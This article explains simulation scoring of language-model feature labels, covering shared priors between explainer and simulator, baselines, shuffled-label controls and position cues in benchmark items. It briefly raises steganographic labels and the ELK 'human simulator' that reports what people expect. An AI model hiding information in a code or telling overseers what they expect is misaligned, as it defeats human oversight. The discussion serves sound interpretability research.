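# Shared priors between explainer and simulator models in simulation scoring of feature labels

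## How does simulation scoring turn a feature label into a number?

Simulation scoring grades short written descriptions of the parts inside a language model. One language model writes a description of a part, and another uses that description to predict, token by token, where in a text the part will be active. The grade is the correlation between these predictions and the part's real activity. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, OpenAI, May 2023) introduced the method. It belongs to automated interpretability, which uses language models to work out what a neural network's components respond to, a task people had done by hand.

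A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers to predict the next one. A neuron is a unit that produces one of these numbers, called its activation at that token. If a neuron has large activations on the names of months and almost none elsewhere, a researcher might label it "names of months". Writing such a label takes a person some minutes, so labeling all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a fairly small model from 2019, would take one person years.

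Neurons are also hard to describe because many of them respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) looks for better units with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few components at a time. The SAE takes the vector of activations x at some layer and computes coefficients c = ReLU(Mx + b), where M and b are learned and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. It then rebuilds x as a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its coefficient. Training penalises both the error of the rebuilt vector and the size of the coefficients, so nearly all coefficients are zero at any one token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes features from SAEs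 that had fewer than 60 non-zero coefficients at once, in dictionaries that could hold 131,000 directions or more.

Here, "feature" means either an SAE direction or a neuron, since both have one numerical value at each token and can be described in the same way. A "label" is the written description of a feature, which many papers call an explanation.

### From excerpts to a score

The OpenAI study involved three roles. The subject model, GPT-2 XL, was the one whose features needed labels. The explainer wrote the labels, and the simulator predicted activations from them. GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator, according to *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht's (2024) course notes on the study.

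Cunningham and colleagues adapted the procedure to SAE features. They ran the subject model over 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, recorded the feature's activation at every token, and rescaled the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. Then they took the 20 fragments with the highest activations, showed five of them to GPT-4 with the number beside each token, and asked when the feature fires. GPT-4 answered with phrases such as "legal terms and court case references". They used top fragments because OpenAI researchers had found that strongly activating excerpts were more useful to the explainer than random ones.

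Next, the simulator receives the label and a text with the activations hidden, and predicts a number from 0 to 10 for each token. OpenAI's faster version does this in a single pass, while a slower version uses a separate prompt for every token. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, reproduced the single-pass version with an open model. The prompt contains three worked examples and then the new text, with the word "unknown" in place of each activation. The model doesn't generate any text. Instead, the program looks up the probability the model assigns to each number from 0 to 10 at each "unknown" and takes the probability-weighted average. If the model puts 80% on 0 and 20% on 5, the predicted activation is 1.

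The simulator cannot access the subject model or the excerpts that the explainer saw. The label is its only information about this feature. The rest of its prediction comes from its training and from the prompt, which in OpenAI's version also included a hint that most activations would be 0.

The last step compares the predictions with the truth. Write $a_{st}$ for the true activation at token $t$ of sequence $s$, and $\hat a_{st}$ for the simulated one. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation over all tokens of all scored sequences, pooled together:

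$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

The bars denote averages over the whole pool. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true activations. A score of 0 means the two have no linear relation, so a high prediction does not indicate a high activation. Scores can also be negative. In Cunningham and colleagues' experiment, the label "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, while "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55.

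Suppose a text has five tokens with true activations 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. A simulator that predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0 scores 0.97, even though it missed the weak activation at the end. If it also predicts 10 on the second token, the score drops to 0.53. If it predicts 10 on the second token and 0 everywhere else, the score is −0.32. Large activations affect the score most, so a label can omit the weak ones and still score well. Doubling every prediction, or adding 3 to all of them, doesn't change the score, so ratings from 0 to 10 can be compared with activations measured in different units.

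The score depends heavily on which texts go into the pool. OpenAI's standard set had ten sequences per neuron, five with top activations and five drawn at random. Cunningham and colleagues likewise scored five strongly activating fragments that the explainer had not seen and five random ones, because ten fragments make only 640 tokens, and a random sample of that size will contain no strong activation unless the feature is very common. Paulo and colleagues put the share of texts that activate a given SAE feature at under 0.01%, and they accept the mixture as a way to get a less noisy score with little compute, but say that taking so many top sequences introduces bias. Both OpenAI and Cunningham and colleagues found much lower scores on random text alone, though part of that gap may reflect the small samples, since a correlation is hard to estimate when the feature hardly ever fires.

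### What OpenAI found in 2023

OpenAI published a GPT-4 label and a score for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Most of the scores were poor. Chen puts the average at 0.160 in a sample of 400 neurons from the release. More than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) count about 1,700, or roughly 0.6% of the total, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, which audits a sample of them. Scores tended to be lower in later layers and much lower for larger subject models. They rose slowly as the explainer became more capable. OpenAI could also raise them by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to a label and having it revise the label based on the neuron's response.

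The highest average in the study came from directions that the researchers had tuned to be explainable. They started with a random direction in the network's activations, had GPT-4 label it and simulate its activations, shifted the direction so that its real activations correlated better with the simulated ones, and repeated the process. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting directions in layer 10 averaged 0.718, against 0.147 for that layer's ordinary neurons. Because the procedure moved each direction towards GPT-4's reading of the label, the 0.718 is weak evidence of how well labels would fit directions chosen on other grounds.

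In OpenAI's summary, a score of 0.8 means that "according to GPT-4" the label accounts for most of what the neuron does when it is most active. The qualification matters because GPT-4 also wrote the label. The researchers checked the score against people's ratings of the labels and against the effect of replacing real activations in the network with simulated ones. They also tried simulators of different sizes. They warned that even a high-scoring label might do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it only describes a correlation.

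Newer scores are often higher. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports mean simulation scores between 0.567 and 0.705, depending on the text collection, for SAE features of the small model Pythia-160M. The difference from 0.160 can't be attributed to better labelling alone, because the subject model, the kind of feature, the length of the texts and the simulator have also changed.

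### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so many pipelines now use simpler tests of the same kind. In one, called detection, a language model is given the label and a batch of whole texts, and predicts which texts activate the feature. The score is usually an accuracy that gives equal weight to activating and non-activating texts, so random guessing scores 0.5.

In fuzzing, the model receives texts with certain tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens fit the label. The feature is active on some marked tokens and inactive on others, so fuzzing tests whether the label identifies the right tokens as well as the right kind of text.

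Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each with Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, would cost $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing, $3,600 by simulation in a single pass, and $18,700 by simulation token by token. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open tools for this work, found a correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the average of detection and fuzzing scores. The scores are clearly but loosely related, and a fault in one may not appear to the same degree in another. Fuzzing is closer to simulation than detection is, because an SAE feature is zero almost everywhere and simulating it mostly means finding the few tokens where it isn't.

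### What the two models have in common

For any of these scores, a language model has to infer what a short label implies about a text, and it relies on a prior to do so. In statistics, a prior is what one believes before seeing the data. Here, it is the model's expectations about text and concepts before it receives any information about the feature.

Suppose a feature fires on "March", "June" and "October" in the five excerpts shown to the explainer. The excerpts fit "names of months" and "March, June and October" equally well, and perhaps also "words common in the dates of news reports". An explainer trained on human writing will most likely produce the first label, because months are a category that people use all the time. A simulator that reads "names of months" will predict activity on "April" for the same reason. But so far neither the explainer nor the simulator has any evidence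 about whether the feature fires on "April", which depends on the subject model.

The explainer and the simulator share such expectations because they learned them from heavily overlapping collections of web pages, books and code, in which the same groupings and associations recur. When one model does both jobs, the training data is identical.

Simulation scoring is not circular, because the true activations come from the subject model. If the simulator predicts activation on "April" and the feature stays at zero there, the score goes down. A shared prior can also be useful, since a label of five or six words only works if the reader fills in the rest the way the writer meant it. The subject model learned from human text too, so many of its features may well follow categories that people would recognise, and for those features the expected label is also the right one. A shared prior would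 be a problem for features that do not follow such categories, if the scored texts contain few places where their activations differ from what the simulator predicts from the expected label.

Researchers have continued to use one model for both roles with models newer than GPT-4. In July 2024, EleutherAI used Llama 3 70B as explainer and scorer in most of the experiments behind its first release of open labelling software. That software became delphi, the library that Paulo and colleagues released with their paper. In their 2025 experiments, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels, while Llama 70B and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the scoring. SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing sparse autoencoders, scores labels by detection, with the same model writing a label and then predicting which held-out sequences activate the feature, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*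 (2025). In van der Ben and colleagues' July 2026 study, Google's Gemini Flash did all the scoring and also wrote the labels, except in a comparison where OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote some of them.

Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers browse features and their labels, is more mixed. One of its labelling methods, described on its *oai_token-act-pair* page, adapts OpenAI's 2023 procedure to newer models. In 2026 its page for one feature of GPT-2 small had a label by GPT-4 Turbo, "words that indicate personal names or locations", and another by GPT-5 that mentions a specific basketball player and runs of repeated numerals. Neither had a score. The scores the site does store often come from models made by companies other than OpenAI. Chen found that, of 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small, Gemini 2.0 Flash had done 500 in February 2025, Llama 3.1 70B another 500 in March,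 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the remaining one.

The explainer and the scorer are sometimes the same model and sometimes come from rival companies, but they all learned what words mean from human writing. A good score may show that the label describes what the subject model computes. It may instead show, at least in part, that the label is what any reader of human text would have expected, and that the scored texts included too few cases where the feature would depart from that expectation.

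## How could shared expectations give a wrong label a high score?

The true activations come from the subject model, so agreement between the explainer and the simulator can't raise a score by itself. A wrong label can score well only if the simulator's predictions are roughly right on the scored tokens anyway.

This could happen in three ways. The simulator may predict well from the text alone, so that the label hardly matters. The two models may fill in a vague label with the same unstated assumptions, and those assumptions may be right even though the label doesn't contain them. Or the label may name a wrong concept that picks out the same tokens as the real trigger in the scored texts. Only the second needs a match between the explainer and the simulator. The other two could happen even if a person had written the label. Each needs its own test, so a researcher who only swaps one simulator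 for another may miss most of the problem.

### Predicting from the text alone

The scored text alone gives the simulator some evidence of where a feature might fire. A simulator that predicts higher activations on names and technical terms than on commas may beat chance for many features, whatever label it receives. This works if the subject model, which also learned from human text, has many features that fire on the words the simulator rates highly. A wrong label then lowers the score only a little, as long as the simulator doesn't rely on it too much.

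A label-free baseline tests for this by scoring the same texts with a rule or model that never receives the label. A shuffled-label control gives the simulator a label written for another feature. Chen counts a score as evidence about the label only if it beats the best of a set of label-free rules on the same items and a shuffled label lowers the simulator's score to that rule's level or below. This standard is demanding because some very crude rules do well on published data.

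Chen's rules use only the way a pipeline builds its items, such as the position of a token or the order of the excerpts, and ignore the words. A baseline that tests for guessing from the words needs to use the words too. The obvious choice is the same simulator with a blank label, though a model that has always received a label may behave oddly without one. A shuffled label avoids that problem, but a simulator given a label about legal terms, for example, may pass over words it would otherwise have picked. This control can therefore understate how well the simulator could score from the text alone, so it seems best to run both.

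### Filling in a vague label

Labels written by language models are often vague. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL. One label was "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. Another was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it's unclear whether that predicts activity on a question mark. Even with "years between 2000 and 2003", they had to decide whether 2000 and 2003 count before they could test the label.

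Suppose the feature behind the punctuation label fires only on periods. Based on the excerpts, the explainer writes "specifically periods" to mean "only periods". A simulator with the same habits of phrasing interprets it that way, predicts no activation on question marks, and scores well. Another reader might take the label to mean "mostly periods" and do worse. The score is accurate for this pair of models, but it overstates how informative the label would be to anyone else.

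Atkinson and Feucht remark that many of the best-performing labels are extremely vague. This could be because shared assumptions often fill the gaps, or because vague labels are good enough for a feature's strongest activations. They also mention a more extreme possibility, steganography, in which labels would predict activations through a code that people can't read. OpenAI's finding that people prefer high-scoring labels makes such a code unlikely in the 2023 data, but it doesn't rule out ordinary conventions that the models share with people.

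To test for a match, researchers can cross explainers with simulators: models A and B each write labels, and each simulates from both sets. If the first letter stands for the explainer and the second for the simulator, the advantage of a match is

$$(r_{AA}-r_{AB})-(r_{BA}-r_{BB}).$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that A's labels score 0.60 with A as simulator and 0.50 with B, while B's labels score 0.55 with A and 0.45 with B. A scores 0.10 higher than B on both sets of labels, so the expression equals zero, and A's top score on its own labels isn't a sign of favouritism. If B had scored 0.55 on its own labels, the expression would equal 0.10, and that gap would need explaining.

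Research on language models as judges shows why the subtraction matters. Several studies had reported that models prefer their own answers when they compare responses to a question, but early tests hadn't checked whether those answers were better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four of the best-known studies and attributed, on average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. Some evidence of bias remained after the correction, but much less than the original studies had suggested.

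Van der Ben and colleagues ran half of a crossed design, with two explainers and one fixed scorer. They measured how well differences between features persisted across explainers and across rewordings of the labels, using a coefficient for which 1 means complete stability. For simulation scores, changing the explainer gave 0.57 on Pythia-160M and 0.44 on a larger model, Apertus-8B, while rewording the labels gave 0.86 and 0.93. The simulator therefore seems to respond more to a label's meaning than to its exact words. But a reworded label can be as vague as the original, and one scorer can't show whether a model has an advantage in reading its own labels.

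Even a full crossing detects only the assumptions that A and B don't share. If every language model treats "specifically periods" as "only periods", all four scores rise equally. When people read it that way too, it's hard to call this a fault, since any short description depends on such conventions.

### When the expected concept and the real trigger coincide

In the best-known example of a wrong label with a high score, a neuron fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but a label that covers every "stop" gets a high score (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*). The neuron comes from the OpenAI study, in which Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with finding it and with first noticing that labels were too broad.

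Neither a label-free baseline nor a shuffled label would detect this error, because the label carries information about the neuron. A simulator that uses it will easily outscore one given a shuffled label such as "names of months". Pairing the explainer with a different simulator model wouldn't help either, because any competent simulator will predict activation on "stop" when the label is "the word 'stop'". The shared prior has its effect earlier, when an explainer that has seen five excerpts produces the most familiar description that fits them.

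One can test the label by scoring it on texts where the two rival labels predict different activations. In "Please stop the car," for example, the broad label predicts activity on "stop" and the narrow one doesn't, so the neuron's real activation shows which label fits better.

Precision is the share of a label's predicted tokens on which the feature fires, and recall is the share of the feature's active tokens that the label predicts. A label that is too broad has high recall and low precision. Gao and colleagues think this problem gets worse as autoencoders grow and their features become more specific. They found precision extremely expensive to measure with GPT-4 as the simulator, so they used short token patterns with wildcards, which a program can match without a language model. For one feature, the pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so its predictions of activity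 were nearly always right but missed almost half of the real activity.

EleutherAI describes simulation scoring as biased toward recall. Experiments by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, suggest that the choice of texts, not the correlation itself, causes this bias. They took the correct concept for a neuron and added random inputs until it covered twice as many, which ought to lower the score. The correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons in their vision and language models when they drew test inputs uniformly, but for only 60% when half the inputs came from the neuron's strongest activations, as in OpenAI's procedure. The results were essentially the same when they used real broader categories instead of random additions.

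### A worked example

The numbers below are invented, but the feature resembles Gao's neuron. The feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The wrong label is "the word 'stop'", and the true label is "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'". To keep the arithmetic simple, activations and predictions are either on or off, and each word is one token.

If there are $N$ tokens, of which $k$ are active, $m$ are predicted active and $o$ are both, the correlation is

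$$r=\frac{N\,o-k\,m}{\sqrt{k\,m\,(N-k)(N-m)}}.$$

In an example with ten excerpts of 64 tokens each, N = 640. The feature fires on one "stop" in each of the five top excerpts, so k = 5, and "stop" appears nowhere else. A simulator given the wrong label marks those five tokens, which gives m = 5, o = 5 and a perfect score of 1.00.

If the simulator is given the true label instead, a weak simulator might mistake which word the feature fires on, and mark "stop" in three places and "don't" in three others. Three of the six marks are correct, so the score is (640 × 3 − 5 × 6) / √(5 × 6 × 635 × 634), or 0.54. A simulator that applies the label correctly scores 1.00.

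If 15 other words in the random excerpts are replaced with plain uses of "stop", as in "bus stop", the wrong label makes the simulator mark 20 tokens. Only five of them are active, so the label's score falls to 0.49. The true label's scores don't change, assuming the weak reader makes the same mistakes as before.

| Label and simulator | No plain "stop" | 15 plain uses of "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| "the word 'stop'", either simulator | 1.00 | 0.49 |
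| "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", weak reader | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", good reader | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A better simulator raises the true label's score from 0.54 to 1.00. It can't lower the wrong label's score, because the weak simulator already interpreted that label correctly, so the two labels can at best tie in the original contexts. Better contexts lower the wrong label's score but don't help a true label that the simulator misinterprets. With the weak simulator, the true label scores only 0.05 higher than the wrong one even in the better contexts. Getting the full gap of 1.00 against 0.49 takes both a better simulator and better contexts.

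The size of the drop follows from a simple approximation. When active and predicted tokens are both rare, the formula comes close to

$$r\approx\sqrt{\frac{o}{m}\times\frac{o}{k}},$$

which is the square root of precision times recall. The correlation therefore treats precision and recall alike, and the tilt toward recall comes from texts with too few chances for a broad label to go wrong. The square root also softens the penalty. One plain "stop" would lower the wrong label's score only to 0.91, and it would take 12 to push it below the weakly read true label.

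Random excerpts rarely contain that many. If a plain "stop" appeared once in every 10,000 tokens, five random excerpts of 64 tokens would include one about 3% of the time. Huang and colleagues make a similar calculation for a label that covers the years 2000 and 2001 when the neuron fires only on 2000.

### Accurate labels that score badly

The label that scores 0.54 in the table has the opposite problem. It is exactly right, but the simulator can't use it to make good predictions, so a researcher who saw only the score would think the label mediocre. This is most likely to happen with labels that describe something unusual.

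A simulator could, for example, have trouble with an accurate label about spelling, because language models don't directly see the letters inside their tokens. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write and sort test sentences for labels, over 95% of the sentences were valid, but most of the mistakes involved properties of form such as spelling. They used a small program for those labels instead.

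Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), at the research lab Transluce, ran into a more technical version of this problem in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. Some neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fire on special tokens, such as the marker that opens a text. Their simulator used the same tokenizer as the subject model and at first couldn't score labels that mentioned these markers. They fixed this by adding four substitute tokens to its vocabulary.

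Other accurate labels describe what a feature does to the subject model's output. EleutherAI examined a feature that fires on many unrelated function words and punctuation marks, but raises the probability of "she" and "her" as the next word. "This feature promotes gendered pronouns" is a good description. But to simulate activations from it, the scorer must predict where the subject model is about to produce such a pronoun, which is much harder than spotting a word. EleutherAI also warns that people don't always write labels with detection or fuzzing scores in mind, and that labels people find good may need other measures.

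These cases mostly show limits of skill or method. A simulator might also give an unusual label a more familiar meaning, for example by treating "'stop' after 'don't'" as "expressions of refusal". The prior, in the strict sense, would cause that error, but a low score alone can't show whether the cause was the prior or a lack of ability.

### Choosing the best of several labels

Some pipelines generate several labels for each feature and keep the one with the highest score. Choi and colleagues generated 25 candidates for every neuron in their model and ranked them by simulation score on 20 strongly activating excerpts and five random ones. They included the random excerpts to penalise broad labels, but the strongly activating excerpts outnumber them four to one, a higher ratio than OpenAI used.

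Selecting the top-scoring label worsens both harms in the worked example. With the weak reader and no plain "stop", the wrong label wins with a score of 1.00, against 0.54 for the true one. With a good reader the two labels tie, and the explainer's prior is likely to determine which one wins. If 24 of the 25 candidates are versions of "the word 'stop'", one of those will probably be selected.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidate labels can also inflate the score. Suppose 25 labels are equally accurate, but their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, partly because some phrasings suit the simulator better. The highest of 25 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about two standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring label would score about 0.10 more than a typical candidate without being any more accurate. Rescoring it on new texts with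 the same simulator would remove the part of that advantage due to luck with the excerpts, but not the part due to phrasing.

Selection can also help an unusual label. For one neuron, Choi and colleagues show five candidate labels. "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, and a label about stability and reliability scored 0.08. The winner, at 0.86, was a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". A simulator can match these fragments directly, and the scored texts evidently distinguished this label from those about more ordinary topics.

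When labels are scored on few texts, the choice of the best label may be mostly noise. Chen used a commercial scoring model to compare 105 published labels for 49 features on two sets of texts, with about ten texts per feature in the newer set. When Chen split either set in half, the top-scoring label differed between the halves for 25% to 31% of features. It differed about as often between the two full sets, so the experiment couldn't show whether the kind of text affected which label scored highest.

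### The "human simulator"

An older form of this worry concerns AI systems that answer questions about information they hold internally. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI predicts what a camera will show. Another part, the reporter, learns to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the training answers in situations simple enough for them to judge.

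Training might produce a "direct translator", which converts the AI's own picture of events into human terms. It might also produce a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers on the training examples, so training doesn't select for one over the other. Their answers differ when someone tampers with the camera in a way that a person wouldn't notice.

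In simulation scoring, the label takes the place of the reporter's answer. A label that describes what the feature computes corresponds to the direct translator, and a label that a person would expect after seeing the top excerpts corresponds to the human simulator (which is different from the simulator that predicts activations). In the original "stop" texts, a good reader gives both labels 1.00, so the score gives no reason to prefer the true one. Solving either problem requires data on which the two candidates differ.

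The analogy does not hold for the source of the right answers. In the vault example, human judgment supplies them, so if people make a mistake, training favours the reporter that copies it. Christiano and colleagues write that they would be "in better shape" with a ground-truth label in place of that judgment. Simulation scoring has such a label, since a researcher can run the subject model on "Please stop the car" and look up the activation.

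Someone still has to think of trying the sentence, though, which restores some of the analogy's force. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the study, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues discuss a hard case in which the model that predicts best may contain nothing that corresponds to a familiar idea like "diamond". Bills and colleagues likewise allow that a neuron may represent a concept that people don't understand or have words for. Nobody could write the true label for such a feature, let alone design sentences to separate it from the expected one. A large random sample of text could still show that the expected label is wrong, because the feature would keep firing in places the label doesn't predict, but it wouldn't provide a better label.

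## Can a simulator score well without using the label?

On some of the best-known public data, a rule that ignores the label does better than the language models that use it. Chen found this both for the fuzzing items on Neuronpedia and for the simulation scores in OpenAI's 2023 release. These rules rely on how the pipelines cut, mark and order their texts, not on expectations about language, so their success isn't evidence of a shared prior. Testing for a prior requires measuring how well a simulator can guess from the words of the text without the label. Such guessing is much less of a problem for features than for the related task of predicting a text classifier's answers.

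### Cues in the fuzzing items

In fuzzing, a model judges whether marked tokens fit a label. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing items for one SAE of GPT-2 small have a very regular format. A typical feature has 20 activating texts and five non-activating ones, each a 17-token window. The site cut the activating windows around the feature's strongest activation, so the peak fell on the ninth token in 91.3% of activating texts across 500 features that Chen drew at random.

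In an activating text, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the text's maximum, so the peak is always marked. A non-activating text has no peak, so the software marks tokens at random. However, it resets to the same random seed for each text, so for a given feature it marks the same positions in every non-activating text, and almost never the centre.

This allows a simple rule that answers "yes" if the ninth token has a mark and "no" otherwise. The rule's balanced accuracy, which gives the two kinds of text equal weight, is 0.979. The language models whose verdicts Neuronpedia stores averaged 0.838 on the same items, with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.864 and Llama 3.1 70B at 0.812.

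However, Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from public code and had to infer which version the site had used. If the marks on non-activating texts were actually placed at random, the centre rule would score 0.880 and beat the stored scorers on only 523 of 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. A rule that counts the marks avoids this problem. Non-activating texts have more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9, because the software sets their number by counting every active token, including weak ones that it leaves unmarked in activating texts. The counting rule scores 0.969 whatever the seed.

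Newer pipelines have changed the cue but not removed it. In 27 recent runs for 12 features of Google's Gemma-2-2B, the windows are 127 tokens long and the peak can fall anywhere, so the centre rule scores only 0.552. Counting marks still scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the stored scorers. In items that Chen built with the current version of delphi, every non-activating text has a mark at the same position, compared with only 4.3% of activating texts. Checking that position alone scores 0.978. SAEBench's detection test avoids this problem by showing texts without marks.

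The marks set an upper limit on what any rule of this kind can achieve. If $P_+$ is the distribution of marks in activating texts and $P_-$ the distribution in non-activating ones, then

$$\text{balanced accuracy}\le \tfrac12\bigl(1+\mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-)\bigr).$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose 90% of activating texts and 10% of non-activating ones have a mark in the centre, and the marks don't differ otherwise. TV is then 0.8, and the best possible rule scores 0.9. If the software gave each non-activating text the marks of a randomly chosen activating text, TV would be 0 and no rule based on marks could beat 0.5 in expectation. Chen derived this fix from the formula but didn't build items with it.

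The language models had no obvious way to learn these cues, since nobody tells a scorer which of its verdicts were right. To test whether they used the centre cue anyway, Chen looked at the items where the centre rule gives the wrong answer, of which there were only 16 per scorer in a set of 50 features. Eleven were activating texts with no mark in the centre, and each of the three models tested accepted nine or ten of them. The other five were non-activating texts with a centre mark, and all three models rejected every one. In these few cases, then, the models rarely followed the centre cue. Their accuracy was somewhat higher on features where the counting rule also did well, with rank correlations of about 0.3, but it remains unclear whether the number of marks influenced them. A score of 0.838 on these items is weak evidence for a label, because one can do better without it, though the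 0.979 does not show that the models used the cues.

The cropping would help a simulator too. Predicting 1 on the centre token and 0 everywhere else gives an average correlation of 0.732 on the same snippets. To see why this is so high, suppose a feature is only ever active on centre tokens. The rule's correlation is then

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}},$$

where $\pi$ is the fraction of tokens that are centre tokens (1/17 here) and $\kappa$ is the standard deviation of the centre activations divided by their mean. If 20 of 25 texts have equal activations in the centre and the other five have none, $\kappa$ is 0.5 and the rule scores 0.89. Real features score lower, partly because some of their activation falls on other tokens.

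### The right text and the right token

OpenAI's simulation sets have no centre cue, but they combine five random texts with the five that activate the neuron most strongly. A predictor that can distinguish the active texts from the inactive ones gets part of the correlation even if it can't identify which tokens are active.

Suppose a feature's activations are 0, 0, 8, 0 in one text and 0, 0, 0, 0 in another. Predicting 1 on every token of the first text and 0 on every token of the second gives a correlation of 0.38. Predicting 1 on the third token of both texts and 0 elsewhere gives 0.65. The score alone doesn't distinguish finding the right text from finding the right position within a text.

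Chen separates them with an exact formula for the simulation score:

$$r=\sqrt{(1-v)(1-\hat v)}\;r_w+\sqrt{v\,\hat v}\;r_b .$$

Here $r_b$ is the correlation between the average true activation of each text and the average predicted one. $r_w$ is the correlation between true and predicted token activations after subtracting each text's own average, so it measures how well the simulator ranks tokens within a text. $v$ is the share of the variance in true activations that lies between texts, and $\hat v$ is the same share for the predictions. The $r_w$ term is the within-sequence part of the score, and the $r_b$ term is the between-sequence part.

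In the small example, one seventh of the true variance is between the two texts, so $\sqrt v$ is 0.38. The predictor that gives every token in a text the same value has $\hat v=1$, so the within-sequence part of its score is zero and its total score is exactly $\sqrt v$, the highest that any predictor of this kind can reach.

For 400 neurons sampled from OpenAI's release, $\sqrt v$ averages 0.288. Reaching that score would require the true average activation of every text, which no simulator has. GPT-4's simulator averaged 0.160. But the release lists each neuron's five strongest texts first, so predicting 1 throughout the first five texts and 0 throughout the rest scores 0.227 and beats GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons.

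The comparison is unfair to GPT-4, because Chen chose the rule after seeing the data and GPT-4 never saw the order of the texts. Still, the result changes how to interpret the low scores that were typical in 2023. A label such as "legal language" might lead a simulator to predict moderate activity throughout a court judgment. If the judgment is one of the top texts, the label gets a positive score without identifying the word that the neuron fires on. Such a label does give information about the neuron, but much less than a token-by-token score suggests.

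### Real labels and shuffled ones

To test whether simulators use their labels at all, Chen used OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, to build texts without the position cue. Each of 49 features from the same GPT-2 SAE normally had five 64-token windows around activating tokens, with the peak activation at a random position, and five random windows of the same length.

Anyone repeating this has to feed GPT-2 the token that marks the beginning of a text. When Chen recomputed activations on the stored snippets, their median correlation with Neuronpedia's values was 0.98 with the token and only 0.08 without it.

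Chen tested two simulators on the new windows. One was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that chooses among fixed answer options instead of writing text. The other was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with OpenAI's original single-pass prompt. As a control, Chen also ran each simulator with shuffled labels.

| Predictor | Mean score on natural windows |
|---|---|
| Jev, real label | 0.331 |
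| Jev, shuffled label | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, real label | 0.194 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, shuffled label | 0.019 |
| Best single position for all features | 0.015 |
| Best position for each feature, chosen from the true activations | 0.171 |
| True average activation of each text | 0.166 |

Both simulators' scores drop almost to zero when the label is wrong. If they had been guessing mainly from the text, much of the score would have remained. Most of Jev's score comes from finding the right tokens within a sequence, which accounts for 0.285 of its 0.331. The evidence for Llama is weaker, because it beat the best position for each feature on only 25 of 49 features, although that comparison favours the position rule, which is chosen using the answers.

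Shuffling the labels also lowers Jev's scores on other data. With GPT-4's labels for the 400 OpenAI neurons, Jev scored 0.197, and shuffling lowered this to 0.017. In a detection test on Neuronpedia snippets, its balanced accuracy was 0.803 with real labels and 0.504, about chance, with shuffled ones. The control can also identify a simulator that ignores labels. Two open models of the same general type as Jev scored 0.012 and 0.000 on the OpenAI neurons, and shuffling made no detectable difference to either. Paulo and colleagues had earlier used shuffled labels as a baseline for a different score, which tests a label against the feature's effect on the subject model's output.

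However, a shuffled label can distract a simulator from other clues in the text, and one of Chen's experiments shows how much the control can underestimate the score possible without a label. Chen trained a small text encoder, with 22.7 million parameters, on Neuronpedia's stored snippets for 360 features to predict which tokens are active. On 100 other features, the encoder scored 0.526 when trained with labels and 0.438, or 83% as much, when trained without them.

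A model that had never had labels could get most of the score, but the standard controls would have missed this. The encoder trained with labels kept only 12% of its score when given a blank label and 31% when given a shuffled one, so it seemed to depend heavily on its labels. These controls measure how much a particular simulator relies on the label, not how much it could have predicted if it had never had labels.

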